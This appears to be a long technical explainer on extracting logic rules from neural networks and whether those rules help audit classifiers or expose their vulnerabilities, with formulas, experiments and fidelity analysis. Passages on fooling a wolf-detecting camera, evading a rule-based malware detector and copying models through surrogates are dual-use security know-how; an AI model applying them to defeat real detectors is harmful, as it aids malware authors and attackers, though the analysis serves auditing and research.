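# Using logic rules extracted from neural networks to reverse engineer them and find their vulnerabilities

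## What is claimed for rules read out of a neural network?

Rule extraction produces readable logic rules, a decision tree or an automaton that describes how a trained machine-learning model makes decisions. Researchers apply it mostly to neural networks. A neural network computes its answer from thousands or millions of numerical weights, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the network labeled one photograph "wolf" and another "dog". An extracted rule replaces the arithmetic with a short logical statement. Rule extraction is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the output of such models understandable to people. Advocates of rule extraction usually recommend it for building trust, complying with the law and detecting bias.

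*PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) presents free software for building neural networks that yield logic rules. Under the heading "Broader impact", it states that people could use such networks "to reverse engineer products, to find vulnerabilities, or to improve system design". A companion paper on the method, *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021), ends with nearly the same sentence, with "algorithms, processes" in place of "products". Both papers support the claim with only one clause, which says that the networks explain their decisions.

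Neither passage mentions attackers. They present finding vulnerabilities as one benefit among several, next to sentences about US and European law, managers and laypeople who need clear explanations, and scientific discovery. Neither paper contains a security experiment. The library paper has a single worked example, a toy problem with four rows of data. The companion paper has a substantial set of experiments on four tasks: predicting whether intensive-care patients recover, telling electoral democracies from other regimes, sorting handwritten digits into odd and even, and naming bird species. The team measured the model's accuracy and the rules' accuracy, length, agreement with the model, extraction time and stability across training runs. None of these six measures would show whether a vulnerability had been found or missed.

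The claim may still be true. Remarks about broader impact are usually guesses about future use, and few readers take them for results. The same authors later made more specific claims. The abstract of *Logic explained networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023), the journal article on the method, claims better classification than decision trees and Bayesian rule lists, with more compact explanations, and does not mention security. *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks* (Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues, 2023), an overview chapter, replaces the sentence about reverse engineering and vulnerabilities with two narrower claims. The first is that people in a survey could use the rules for tasks such as detecting biased models, and that the rules served them better than the feature scores produced by LIME, a widely used explanation method. The second, which the chapter credits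 to the journal article, is that the rules can help to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that the model gets them wrong.

Spotting a biased model is part of an auditor's job, so the survey is directly relevant to the original claim. The result on adversarial examples is less relevant, because detecting an altered input is a defence against an attack already under way. It doesn't show whether someone who had read the rules could have designed the attack.

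### What the rules are made of

The models are classifiers, which take an input and return a label from a fixed list. The method works with concepts, which are human-readable properties that are true or false of an input, such as "has grey legs". It uses concepts because a rule about the brightness of individual pixels in a photograph would not be useful.

Barbiero and colleagues split classification into two steps. A concept encoder, g (which they call a "concept decoder"), turns the raw input into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. A concept classifier, f, turns those scores into a label. In the bird experiment, g is an image-recognition network that estimates 108 attributes of the bird in the picture, and f uses them to choose among 200 species. One extracted rule amounts to the claim that a bird is a black-billed cuckoo if and only if it has grey legs and a brown crown.

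That rule describes only f. If g labels a brown crown as black, f receives a wrong list of attributes and returns the wrong species, but the rule still correctly describes what f did with the list. Many of the errors an image classifier can make occur in g, which the rules don't describe.

Some systems need no encoder, or only a trivial one. The columns of a hospital record, for example, are more or less concepts already, so f is nearly the whole model. One rule from the intensive-care experiment predicts recovery if and only if the record shows no liver disease, no stroke and no malignancy. This rule doesn't depend on an image-reading stage that could make errors, but it still simplifies f. In this experiment, the extracted rules agreed with the network only about 79% of the time.

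Three connectives do the work of combining concepts. AND (written ∧) makes a statement that is true when both parts are true, OR (∨) makes one that is true when at least one part is, and NOT (¬) reverses a part. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate the first two with pictures of people. A photograph of a face might give the rule "nose AND lips, therefore human", and a photograph of someone from behind might give "feet AND hair AND ears, therefore human". Each is a rule for one case. Joining them with OR produces a rule for the whole class:

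(nose ∧ lips) ∨ (feet ∧ hair ∧ ears) → human

The toy problem in the library paper also needs NOT. Its label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, so the rule is (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ ¬x₁). A rule for a class covers more than the short rules for single cases, but it can grow very long. Much of the work in extracting rules is therefore deciding what to leave out.

Since the rules leave things out, somebody has to check them against the network. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks*, write it as an average over N samples, which amounts to:

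fidelity = (number of inputs on which rules and network agree) ÷ N

Rules with 95% fidelity disagree with the network on one input in twenty. Fidelity is how often the rules match the network's output, while accuracy is how often they give the correct answer. An auditor needs rules that reproduce a bad network's mistakes, and such rules have high fidelity but low accuracy. Fidelity may also be much lower on kinds of input other than those used to measure it.

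### One rule, two readers

The library paper has a rule that shows why the choice of reader matters:

snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf

Barbiero and colleagues use the wolf example to illustrate how a formula can reveal a bias in how training data were collected. They did not train a wolf classifier to produce it.

An auditor who reads "snow and tree, therefore wolf" will suspect that most of the wolves in the training photographs stood in snowy woods. Snow would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The rule alone doesn't prove this, because it describes the network, not the training photographs. Someone can check by counting the photographs of wolves without snow, and can add pictures of wolves on grass and dogs in snow before retraining the network.

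Suppose the classifier runs on a camera that watches a sheepfold and sounds an alarm when it detects a wolf. The same rule is then close to a set of instructions for defeating the alarm. A picture of a snowy wood, held in front of the lens, should set it off with no wolf present. The double arrow also implies a worse failure. It means "if and only if", so the classifier should answer "wolf" only when it detects both snow and a tree, and a real wolf on bare ground should pass without an alarm. The one-way version, "snow and tree, therefore wolf", implies only the false alarm. People who discuss such rules in words tend to drop this distinction.

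Both tricks count as adversarial examples, though simple ones. The better-known kind changes an image by amounts too small for a person to notice, and in a two-part pipeline that change acts on g. The rule would still be somewhat useful there, since it identifies snow as the concept the attacker has to make g falsely detect.

The auditor and the attacker need different things from the rule. The auditor can accept one that holds on ordinary photographs, because the camera will mostly take those. The attacker means to supply something unusual, such as a printed picture of a wood held up to the lens in July, and the people who extracted the rule probably never tested it on anything like that. But the attacker needs only one trick that works, while the auditor would like to find every fault, so it is not obvious in advance which of them will get more out of the rule.

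Anthony and colleagues trained logic explained networks to tell malicious Windows programs from harmless ones, using 800,000 labelled samples, half of them malicious. They argue that cybersecurity experts need to understand how a detector classifies files. The concepts here are properties that a program file either has or lacks, and the program's author chooses at least some of them. A rule that lists the properties that make a file look malicious would therefore be useful both to analysts and to people writing malware to evade the detector.

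Reverse engineering ordinary software means working out a program's structure and logic from the finished product, and both attackers and defenders do it. InformIT's *Reverse Engineering and Program Understanding* explains that attackers do it because random input almost never reaches all the paths through a program, so a serious attack requires knowing what the program will accept at each stage. Extracted rules might supply that kind of knowledge about a classifier, but experiments are needed to show whether they do so well enough to matter.

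### Four claims in one

"Reverse engineer" and "find vulnerabilities" cover several different achievements, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others. It helps to separate four claims:

1. The rules match the network. The test is fidelity, on inputs that somebody has specified.
2. The rules expose faults to an auditor. One can test this by taking a model with a known fault, handing the rules to people who do not know about it, and comparing them with people who have some other explanation or none.
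3. The rules help someone change a decision. The test is to attack the model with and without the rules, and to compare how often the attack works or how many attempts it takes.
4. The rules help someone copy the model, that is, build a working imitation from its answers. Here the comparison is how many answers the copier needs, with and without the rules, to reach a given level of agreement.

Of the other three claims on the list, only copying nearly requires high fidelity. Rules that agreed with f on every input would already be a copy of f, although someone copying an image classifier would still have to find or train a replacement for g. For an audit, a rough rule that is wrong a tenth of the time but mentions snow is enough to prompt the auditor to re-examine the photographs. Changing a decision may take even less, since it requires only one rule that holds near one input. Perfect fidelity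 also doesn't guarantee any of the three. The rules could match f exactly while the only serious fault is in g, or while every concept they mention is something an attacker cannot change, such as a patient's age.

The word "products" in the original claim raises a further difficulty. People reverse engineer what somebody else has built, but Barbiero and colleagues describe their networks as explainable by design, meaning that the builder gives the network a special first layer and trains it with an added penalty that favours reliance on few concepts. Somebody else's product is unlikely to have that layer. In the overview chapter, Ciravegna and colleagues describe a way round this, which is to train a logic explained network on the other model's answers instead of the true labels, then extract rules from it. This second network is a surrogate, a model trained to imitate the first. Its rules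 describe the surrogate directly, but the product only as far as the imitation is good. People also copy models by training on their answers, so in this setting an auditor who reverse engineers a product and a thief who copies it take much the same steps.

### What each party can get at

Auditors and attackers can use the same tools, but they differ in their access to the model. Barbiero and colleagues aim their library at non-specialists and released it under a licence that allows academic and commercial use. It takes a few lines of code to run.

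Anyone who has a network's weights can extract the rules themselves, provided the network has the right design. This includes the developer, any auditor the developer gives access to, and everyone else if the developer publishes the model for download. They use the weights to see which concepts matter for a label, run a collection of inputs through the network and record its outputs. A developer therefore can't hide the rules from them by keeping its own copy secret.

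Customers, outside researchers and many attackers can only send the network inputs and read its answers. They can train a surrogate on those answers, but this takes queries and a list of concepts, and they normally have to guess the developer's own list.

A third group has a published rule set but no access to the model. This group might include a regulator who receives documentation, or a member of the public who reads an explanation of how a bank scores loan applications. How much of the model the rules reveal depends on the system. For an image classifier, they describe f but not g, so the reader learns what counts towards "wolf" but not which pixels make g detect snow. For a model that works on tables of records, the rules can reveal most of the model, provided that they match f closely.

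An attacker can hold more than one of these positions at once. Having both the published rules and query access deserves particular attention because it requires no break-in. A loan applicant who has read the bank's rules and can submit trial applications knows which entries to vary, and learns from each reply whether the rule still holds.

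## How are logic rules extracted from a network?

Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since the early 1990s. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 methods for turning what a trained model has learned into a form that people can read. The methods an auditor or attacker can use depend on their access to the network. Some methods require control over its training, some require its weights after training, and some require only its outputs.

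The entropy-based method, which is behind the claim about vulnerabilities, requires control over training because it depends on the special first layer and the penalty that Barbiero and colleagues build into the concept classifier, f. They extract the rules after training.

### Choosing a few concepts

Each class has its own copy of the special layer, so a classifier for 200 bird species has 200 copies, and each selects its own list of concepts. The formulas here are for one class with k candidate concepts.

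The starting point is a relevance score. Concept j feeds into the neurons of the layer through a set of weights, W_j, and its score is the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm):

γ_j = ‖W_j‖₁

If all of a concept's weights are near zero, the concept can hardly affect the answer, and its score is near zero too. A softmax function then converts the k scores into shares that add up to 1:

α_j = exp(γ_j ÷ τ) ÷ [exp(γ_1 ÷ τ) + … + exp(γ_k ÷ τ)]

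One concept's share can grow only if other shares shrink. The user sets the temperature, τ, which controls how evenly the shares are spread. At a very high temperature all the shares are nearly equal, and at a temperature close to zero the leading concept has almost all of the total. Barbiero and colleagues used 0.7 for their hospital and bird data and 5 for their other two tasks.

The layer next divides every share by the largest one, and multiplies each concept's input, c_j, by the result:

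α̃_j = α_j ÷ max(α)  and  c̃_j = α̃_j × c_j

The leading concept's value therefore passes through unchanged, while the value of a concept with a rescaled share of 0.05 is multiplied by 0.05 before it reaches the rest of the network. Everything after this layer is an ordinary neural network.

So far nothing keeps the list of concepts short. That is the job of the penalty, which Barbiero and colleagues add to the usual classification loss:

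total loss = classification loss + λ × H(α), where H(α) = −Σ α_j log α_j

H is the entropy of the shares, summed over all the classes when there are several. It is 0 when one concept has the whole share and reaches its maximum, log k, when all k concepts have equal shares. λ sets how much accuracy is traded for a shorter list, and the experiments used values from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³.

A more familiar option is to penalise the size of the weights directly. Barbiero and colleagues compared this with the entropy penalty on a toy dataset with four inputs, where one of the labels depended only on the first two. For that label, the third input kept a rescaled share of about 0.99 under the direct penalty, but the network discarded it under the entropy penalty.

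### From concepts to a formula

Once the network is trained, anyone who has it and a collection of inputs can carry out the extraction:

1. Keep only the concepts whose rescaled share is at least 0.5.
2. Run the inputs through the network. For each one, round every remaining concept score to 1 if it is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, and do the same with the network's output.
3. Enter each result as a row in a table, with the concepts on the left and the network's answer on the right. Barbiero and colleagues call this an empirical truth table, because it holds only combinations that occurred in the data.
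4. Turn every row with the answer 1 into an AND clause, putting NOT in front of each concept that is 0.
5. Count the inputs that each clause covers, which is its support. Starting with the best-supported clause, join clauses with OR for as long as this improves the rule's accuracy on a separate validation set.
6. Shorten the result with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which merges clauses that differ in a single concept. For example, (person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose) becomes just "nose".

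The toy problem in the library paper by Barbiero and colleagues is the exclusive-or of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Suppose we add a third input, x₃, that varies but is unrelated to the label.

If the three relevance scores start out equal, each share is one third and the entropy is log 3, or about 1.10. Training can push x₃'s share towards zero, which lowers the entropy to log 2, or about 0.69. This doesn't raise the classification loss, because x₃ never helped with the classification. Removing x₂ as well would lower the entropy to 0, but x₁ on its own gives no information about an exclusive-or. The network could then only guess, and its classification loss would rise by about 0.69. The library's example code sets λ to 0.00001, so removing x₂ would reduce the penalty by only about 0.000007. Training therefore removes x₃ and keeps x₂.

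Say the relevance scores end up at 3, 3 and 1, with a temperature of 0.7. The rescaled share of x₃ is then exp((1 − 3) ÷ 0.7), or about 0.06, which is far below 0.5. With x₃ gone, the truth table has four different rows:

| x₁ | x₂ | Network's answer | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

Joining the two clauses gives (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ ¬x₁). The simplification step can't merge them because they differ in both inputs, so this is the final rule.

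It helps a great deal to discard irrelevant concepts such as x₃ before drawing up the table, because the simplification step can't always remove them. With x₃ still in the table, there would be four positive rows, and Quine–McCluskey would merge them into the same formula only if all four occurred in the data. If no input had x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1, the rule would be (¬x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂), with a meaningless condition on x₃. Real datasets with a hundred concepts never contain every combination.

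The procedure can also go wrong. The cut-off in step 1 applies to the rules but not to the network. If x₂'s rescaled share had settled at 0.4, the network would still receive x₂ at reduced strength and might still solve the problem, but the table would have only an x₁ column, and the same x₁ value would lead sometimes to 0 and sometimes to 1. The table also has no rows for combinations that never occurred in the data. Before any simplification, these combinations satisfy no clause, so the rule gives a "no" whatever the network would do. An attacker's unusual input is likely to be one of these combinations.

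Step 5 should worry an auditor more, because it is likely to leave out clauses that correctly describe the network's mistakes. Barbiero and colleagues measure an explanation's accuracy against the true labels, not the network's answers, so including such a clause will tend to lower the accuracy. An auditor would do better to select clauses by how well they agree with the network's answers, which should be a small change to the software.

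### The experiments of 2021

Barbiero and colleagues used public datasets for their four tasks. The hospital dataset, MIMIC-II, described about 32,500 intensive-care patients using 90 features. V-Dem, a database of political regimes in 202 countries since 1789, supplied 82 indices, such as freedom of expression. For the MNIST handwritten digits, the concepts were the ten digits. The bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs. Its attribute labels were noisy, so the team marked an attribute as present only if at least half the photographs of that species had it.

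These are the shares of unseen cases that each model classified correctly, in percent:

| Task | Entropy-based network | Decision tree | Ordinary network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II (recovery) | 79.05 | 77.53 | 77.81 | 78.88 |
| V-Dem (democracies) | 94.51 | 85.61 | 94.53 | 93.08 |
| MNIST (odd or even) | 99.81 | 99.75 | 99.72 | 99.96 |
| CUB (bird species) | 92.95 | 81.62 | 93.10 | 91.88 |

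With its special layer, the entropy-based network was never more than 0.15 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. It beat decision trees by 11 points on the bird dataset, although the team had limited the height of the trees to keep their rules short, and taller trees might have done better. Bayesian rule lists, which build a classifier from frequent patterns in the data, reached 91.23% accuracy on V-Dem and 99.80% on the digit dataset.

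Those scores are for the networks. The team also scored the extracted rules using the F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and misses. The Bayesian rule lists scored slightly higher than the entropy-based rules on all four tasks, for example 96.02 against 95.24 on the birds. The entropy-based rules had the advantage of being short enough for people to read. On the hospital data they averaged 3.5 terms, against 58 for the rule lists and 67 for the trees. Training a network and extracting rules for all 200 birds took about three minutes on one computer with a consumer graphics card, while the rule lists took three days. This matters for security because the time and hardware needed won't keep anyone from trying.

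Each class has its own layer, so nothing in the method ensures that the rules for opposite classes are themselves opposites. The hospital rule for recovery excludes anyone with liver disease, a stroke or a malignancy, while the rule for non-recovery requires either a malignancy or high age together with one other condition. A younger patient who has had a stroke but has no malignancy satisfies neither rule, but the network still assigns that patient to one of the two classes.

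### Reading rules from the weights

The entropy-based method shapes the network during training, but its rules still come from watching what the network does with a set of inputs. AIhub's *TELL* (2025) criticises the approach on this ground, since rules obtained afterwards may not match the model's behaviour. It describes a different layer whose rules follow directly from its weights. The inputs must be 0 or 1 and the weights must be positive. In its worked example, the layer computes

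5x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 2.5

and answers "yes" when the result is above zero. So one only needs to find the sets of inputs whose weights add up to more than 2.5. x₁ is enough alone, and x₂ and x₃ are enough together, but neither of those two suffices by itself. The rule is x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃), and it is exact for every possible input, including those that nobody has tried.

Requiring positive weights restricts what the network can represent. Switching an input on can never turn a "yes" into a "no", so such a layer can't represent exclusive-or. That would take at least two layers, with the negated inputs supplied as well. Like the entropy-based method, this method is available only to whoever builds the network.

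*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroLogic, a method that an auditor can use on a finished network because it requires no special layer. The auditor needs the network's weights, the activity of individual neurons and a set of labelled inputs. For each class, Geng and colleagues look for neurons that are active on at least 95% of the inputs from that class and are specific to it. They then go back one layer and find the neurons that contribute most to these, measured by weight times activity. For each contributing neuron, they search for the threshold that best separates the class from all the others.

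A statement such as "neuron 5 is above its threshold" is true or false for any input, so it can serve as a concept. The rest of the procedure resembles the truth table. Geng and colleagues record which statements hold for each input in the class, turn each pattern into an AND clause and join the clauses with OR. On ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the resulting rules classified 71.27% of the images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the network. On a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons, the rules classified 89.38% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.64% for the network. DeepRED, an extraction method from 2016, crashed every time the team ran it on the digit classifier.

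The last step is to translate the neurons into something familiar, because nobody could read the rules without this. The rules for the digits had more than 1,600 clauses per class, all about numbered neurons. Translation worked well for a tiny network that classified irises by their measurements, where one rule became "short petal, therefore setosa". For the digits, the team replaced each neuron with a simpler test of whether the bright pixels overlapped with a template, and accuracy fell to 83.44%. For ResNet50, they covered up parts of each picture to find the region that made a statement true, and then people looked at those regions and named them.

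An auditor should treat these names with caution. One of the translated rules is

nose ∧ ears ∧ legs → English springer

The rule covers all 892 springer pictures that Geng and colleagues counted. But other breeds of dog also have a nose, ears and legs, and a count of springers doesn't show how many other dogs would satisfy the rule. Presumably the neurons distinguish springers by some detail that the word "nose" leaves out. The paper also gives two accounts of neuron 1196 in pictures of garbage trucks. In one passage it responds to the road and nearby buildings, and in another to the body of the truck. This may be a slip, but an auditor would need to know which is right, because a classifier that recognises trucks by the road has learned a shortcut.

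### Learning rules from the answers

Customers and most outside researchers can't see a network's neurons. They can train a second network as a surrogate, as Ciravegna and colleagues suggest, or fit rules directly to the original network's answers. For models that read sequences, researchers often fit an automaton, a diagram of states and the transitions between them.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) extracts rules with an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of 100 rule sets, each a list of rules in the form "if these conditions hold, then this label", plus a default label for cases that no rule covers. It scores each rule set by its fidelity, combines the better ones, makes random changes, and repeats this for 200 generations. When fidelity was the only goal, the rule sets grew long. When the team also rewarded brevity, the average rule set for a heart-disease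 dataset shrank from 132 conditions to 7, while its accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%.

They also tested whether rules could be extracted without the training data. They generated as many random inputs as there were records in the original dataset, keeping each feature within its normal range, and ran them through the network. Rules evolved from the network's outputs, without the reward for brevity, reached 83.5% on the heart data, down from 90.0%, and 92.7% on the breast cancer data, down from 94.7%. Anyone who can query the network and knows the features and their ranges could do this. However, the networks were very small and the data was tabular. The approach would probably fail on an image classifier, because random pixels almost never form a picture.

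Kodavanti and colleagues kept the records with extreme values out of training and found that the evolved rules often classified them more accurately than the network did. On the breast cancer data, the rules were right on about 90.9% of these records and the network on about 75.9%. This is good news for a hospital that wants a simpler classifier. But the rules must disagree with the network on at least 15% of these records, and the network is wrong in most of those disagreements. An auditor using the rules to look for the network's faults would miss these errors.

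In *From MLPs to Logic*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie train a decision tree to imitate the network and turn each path through the tree into a rule. This also needs only the network's answers on a set of inputs. The rules reproduce the tree exactly, but they note that the tree only approximates the network. The tree gave 14 rules for breast cancer and 31 for diabetes, and much of the paper is about how to cut these down.

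Their most successful approach on the breast cancer data borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. A rule's value is the difference it makes to the model's output, averaged over every possible set of the other rules:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of rules, S runs through all sets of rules that leave out rule i, and v(S) is the output when only the rules in S are active. Suppose there are two rules, A and B, and the output is 0.50 with neither, 0.80 with A alone, 0.60 with B alone and 0.85 with both. A adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.275. B's value, calculated the same way, is 0.075.

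Alsowail and colleagues kept only the rules with the highest values. For breast cancer, 4 of the 14 rules remained, and their accuracy rose from 89% to 92%, compared with 94% for the original network. For diabetes, 8 of the 31 rules remained, and their accuracy rose from 72% to 73%, compared with 77% for the original network. They then built a new network that can't depart from the remaining rules, but we learn nothing more about the original network from that guarantee.

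This kind of pruning suits someone who wants a compact classifier, but it is riskier in an audit because each rule's value is an average over many patients. A rule that applies to one patient in ten thousand has a value close to zero, however bad its recommendation, so it is among the first to be removed. An auditor should therefore also read the discarded rules.

### A malware detector

The clearest security application so far is the malware detector in *Logically Explainable Malware Detection* (Anthony, Giannini and colleagues, 2024), a logic explained network trained on 600,000 files from the public EMBER dataset and tested on 200,000. Using the 1,000 most informative features, it classified 92.3% of the test files correctly and caught 91.2% of the malware. The black-box detectors in the comparison scored between 93% and 95%. The network wrongly flagged 6.5% of harmless files, or about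 65 false alarms on a computer with a thousand harmless programs, which would make it hard to use in practice.

One of the extracted rules for individual files is

has_write_execute_section ∧ ¬has_debug → malware

One rule applies to a program that has a section it can both write to and run, and that carries no debugging information. A cybersecurity expert who reviewed the rules found this one plausible because malware can use such a section to inject code into itself. Another rule combines a section of random-looking data with the absence of a digital signature. The expert took this as a sign of packing, which means compressing or encrypting a program's code. The expert judged all the sample rules meaningful, but found them more general than the rules an earlier method had produced from a small part of the dataset.

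A rule for malware in general is longer than the short rules for single files. In a smaller experiment by Anthony and colleagues, with 25,000 files and at most 25 features, joining all the clauses produced a formula of 42,175 terms. Keeping only the clauses that improved accuracy, as in the 2021 method, reduced it to about 20 terms, but this tends to favour clauses that catch a lot of malware but also raise more false alarms. Their own variant first selects clauses by precision, the share of a clause's flagged files that are malicious, then raises and lowers the cut-off until accuracy stops improving. It gave a formula of 225 terms with higher fidelity than the 20-term version.

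The short formula is easier for a malware author to use but riskier to rely on. Adding debugging information to a file stops the rule above from applying, but the detector may still flag the file for a reason described in another clause, and a shorter published formula includes fewer of those clauses.

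## How closely do the rules match the network?

Fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree, describes only the inputs in the test. An auditor would like a more general figure:

fidelity on D = probability that R(x) = M(x), when x comes from D

Here R is the rule set, M is the model and D is a source of inputs. The same rules might match the sheepfold camera's wolf classifier on 99.9% of ordinary photographs but on none of the printed pictures held up to the lens.

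### The published scores

Barbiero and colleagues measured the fidelity of their rules on all four tasks. They also measured consistency by repeating the training on different parts of the data and counting how often the same concepts appeared in the resulting rules. The table includes the fidelity of ψ networks, an earlier design by some of the same researchers. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Fidelity | Fidelity of ψ network | Consistency |
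|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II (recovery) | 79.11 | 51.63 | 28.75 |
| V-Dem (democracies) | 90.90 | 69.67 | 46.25 |
| MNIST (odd or even) | 99.63 | 65.68 | 100.00 |
| CUB (bird species) | 99.86 | 77.34 | 35.52 |

The newer rules match their networks much better than the ψ network's rules, which agreed with their network on the hospital data about as often as chance. But even the newer hospital rules give a different answer from the network for about one patient in five. The network gives the wrong answer about as often, so an auditor who finds a bad recommendation in these rules can't assume that the network makes it too.

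The bird score is also hard to interpret because the paper's one-sentence definition of fidelity doesn't make clear how the team combined the scores of the 200 rules. If the team scored each rule separately, as a yes-or-no test for one species among 200, a useless rule that always answered "no" would agree with the network on about 99.5% of the photographs.

The fidelity table in the paper has the heading "Out-of-distribution fidelity", but the text describes five-fold cross-validation. The team divided a dataset into five parts, trained on four of them, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The test photographs were new to the network, but they came from the same collection as the training photographs. An out-of-distribution input would be a child's drawing of a cuckoo, or a picture that someone had altered to confuse the classifier. The experiment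 contained no inputs like these. A reader who trusted the heading would wrongly conclude that the rules match the network on 99.86% of them, a mistake that would matter most in a security review.

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, notes that the literature often uses "fidelity" to mean the rules' agreement with the training data, not with the network. Other papers report only accuracy, which can leave a wide range of possible agreement. For example, Geng and colleagues report 71% accuracy for their ResNet50 rules and 76% for the network. The two could agree on as many as 95% of the images if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, or as few as 47% if they made their mistakes on different images. The range for the digit classifier is much narrower, from 87% to 92%, because both the rules and the network are usually right.

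The bird rules match their network almost perfectly, yet their consistency across training runs is only about 36%. This doesn't make the rules wrong, because each run produces a new network and the networks may differ. Many birds have several attributes that identify them equally well, and training could settle on any of these. The odd-or-even rules can't vary in this way because they need all ten digits.

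The settings also affect the rules. Varying the temperature and the weight of the entropy penalty on the V-Dem data kept the networks' average accuracy between 94.05% and 94.86%, but the average length of the rules ranged from 1.6 to 3.3 terms. Auditors and attackers may therefore learn little about a new version of a network from the previous version's rules, even if the developer retrains it on nearly the same data.

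### What a test set can miss

Suppose an auditor tries 10,000 inputs and finds that the rules and the network agree on every one. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)^10,000

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. So at 95% confidence the true disagreement rate could be as high as 0.03%, and a system that handles a million inputs a day could depart from its rules about 300 times a day. When n tests find no disagreements, this upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n. One-fifth of the bird dataset is about 2,360 photographs, so even perfect agreement on that many would leave a possible disagreement rate of up to 0.13%.

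Disagreements may also lie close together. If they all occur in a region that contains one input in 100,000, the chance that 10,000 random tests all miss it is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. The auditor would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of hitting the region at least once, and ten times as many if it contained one input in a million.

Both calculations assume that test inputs are drawn at random from the same source as everyday inputs. But an attacker who finds the region can choose every input from it, and the rules may be wrong on all of them. An auditor with access to the network can also search for disagreements, for example by changing one concept at a time in inputs that only just satisfy a rule. This should find more disagreements than random testing, but it would not provide an estimate of how common they are.

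### What the rules leave out

A bigger test set doesn't help with gaps that the extraction method itself creates. The most obvious gap is that the test misses mistakes made by the concept encoder, g. When g makes a mistake, the rules and the concept classifier, f, receive the same wrong concepts. They will probably agree on the wrong species, and their agreement counts as a success. Fidelity can therefore be 99.86% even if the encoder is easy to fool.

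Rounding the concept scores can also make the rules differ from the network. Barbiero and colleagues point out that the pairs of scores (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both round to (0, 1). If f answers "yes" only when the two scores add up to more than 1, it answers "no" to the first pair, which adds up to 0.8, and "yes" to the second, which adds up to 1.1. No rule about the rounded scores can reproduce both answers. The paper's remedy is to split a concept into finer ones, which would make the rules longer.

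The odd-or-even task shows the problem with combinations of concepts that never occurred in the data. Its rules average exactly 50 terms, which fits a rule with five clauses, each requiring one digit and excluding the other nine. Ten concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, but a dataset of single digits contains little besides the ten in which exactly one concept is true. If g scores a scrawl at 0.4 for a 3 and 0.4 for a 5, both scores round to 0, and the scrawl satisfies neither the rule for odd numbers nor the rule for even ones. The network will still give an answer, presumably "odd".

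The low fidelity on the hospital data probably comes from the simplification, which leaves only a few terms to describe a network with 90 inputs. Neither the encoder nor rounding can explain it, because that task has no encoder and the team had already converted the continuous measurements into yes-or-no categories.

For each digit, Geng and colleagues deleted every clause with fewer than three active neurons, judging that these came from outliers and misclassified images. For the digit 0, the ten deleted clauses covered only 32 of the training images, which an auditor would want to look at first.

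### Concept leakage

Rounding concept scores can do harm because their exact values often contain more than noise. Researchers call it concept leakage when the scores contain information about the label that the true values of the concepts lack. Most work on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts first and then use them to predict a label, as the two-step pipeline of Barbiero and colleagues does. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) traces the idea to two 2021 studies, by Margeloiu and colleagues and by Mahinpei and colleagues. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), the study by Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous concept scores can let the label predictor exploit information about other concepts or about the label itself.

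For example, suppose a classifier has to separate two equally common species, A and B. Half the birds of each species have a brown crown, so a brown crown doesn't help tell them apart. But g might learn to score a brown crown at 0.6 on species A and 0.7 on species B. Then f can identify the species of every brown-crowned bird from the score. Both scores round to 1, so any extracted rule contains only "brown crown" and omits the real basis for the decision.

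*In Defense of Information Leakage* also points out that predicting the concepts accurately does not rule this out. In the example, g predicts every crown correctly.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced a score for this, which later benchmarks have adopted. *CBM-Bench* (2026) writes it, for concept i, as

CTL_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i, y) ÷ H(y) − I(c_i, y) ÷ H(y))

CTL stands for concept-to-label leakage. H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the label, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. The concept's predicted score is ĉ_i and its true value is c_i. With two equally common species, H(y) is 1 bit. Knowing the true crown colour removes none of this uncertainty. Knowing the predicted score removes all of it for half of the birds and none for the rest, an average of 0.5 bits, so the leakage is 0.5.

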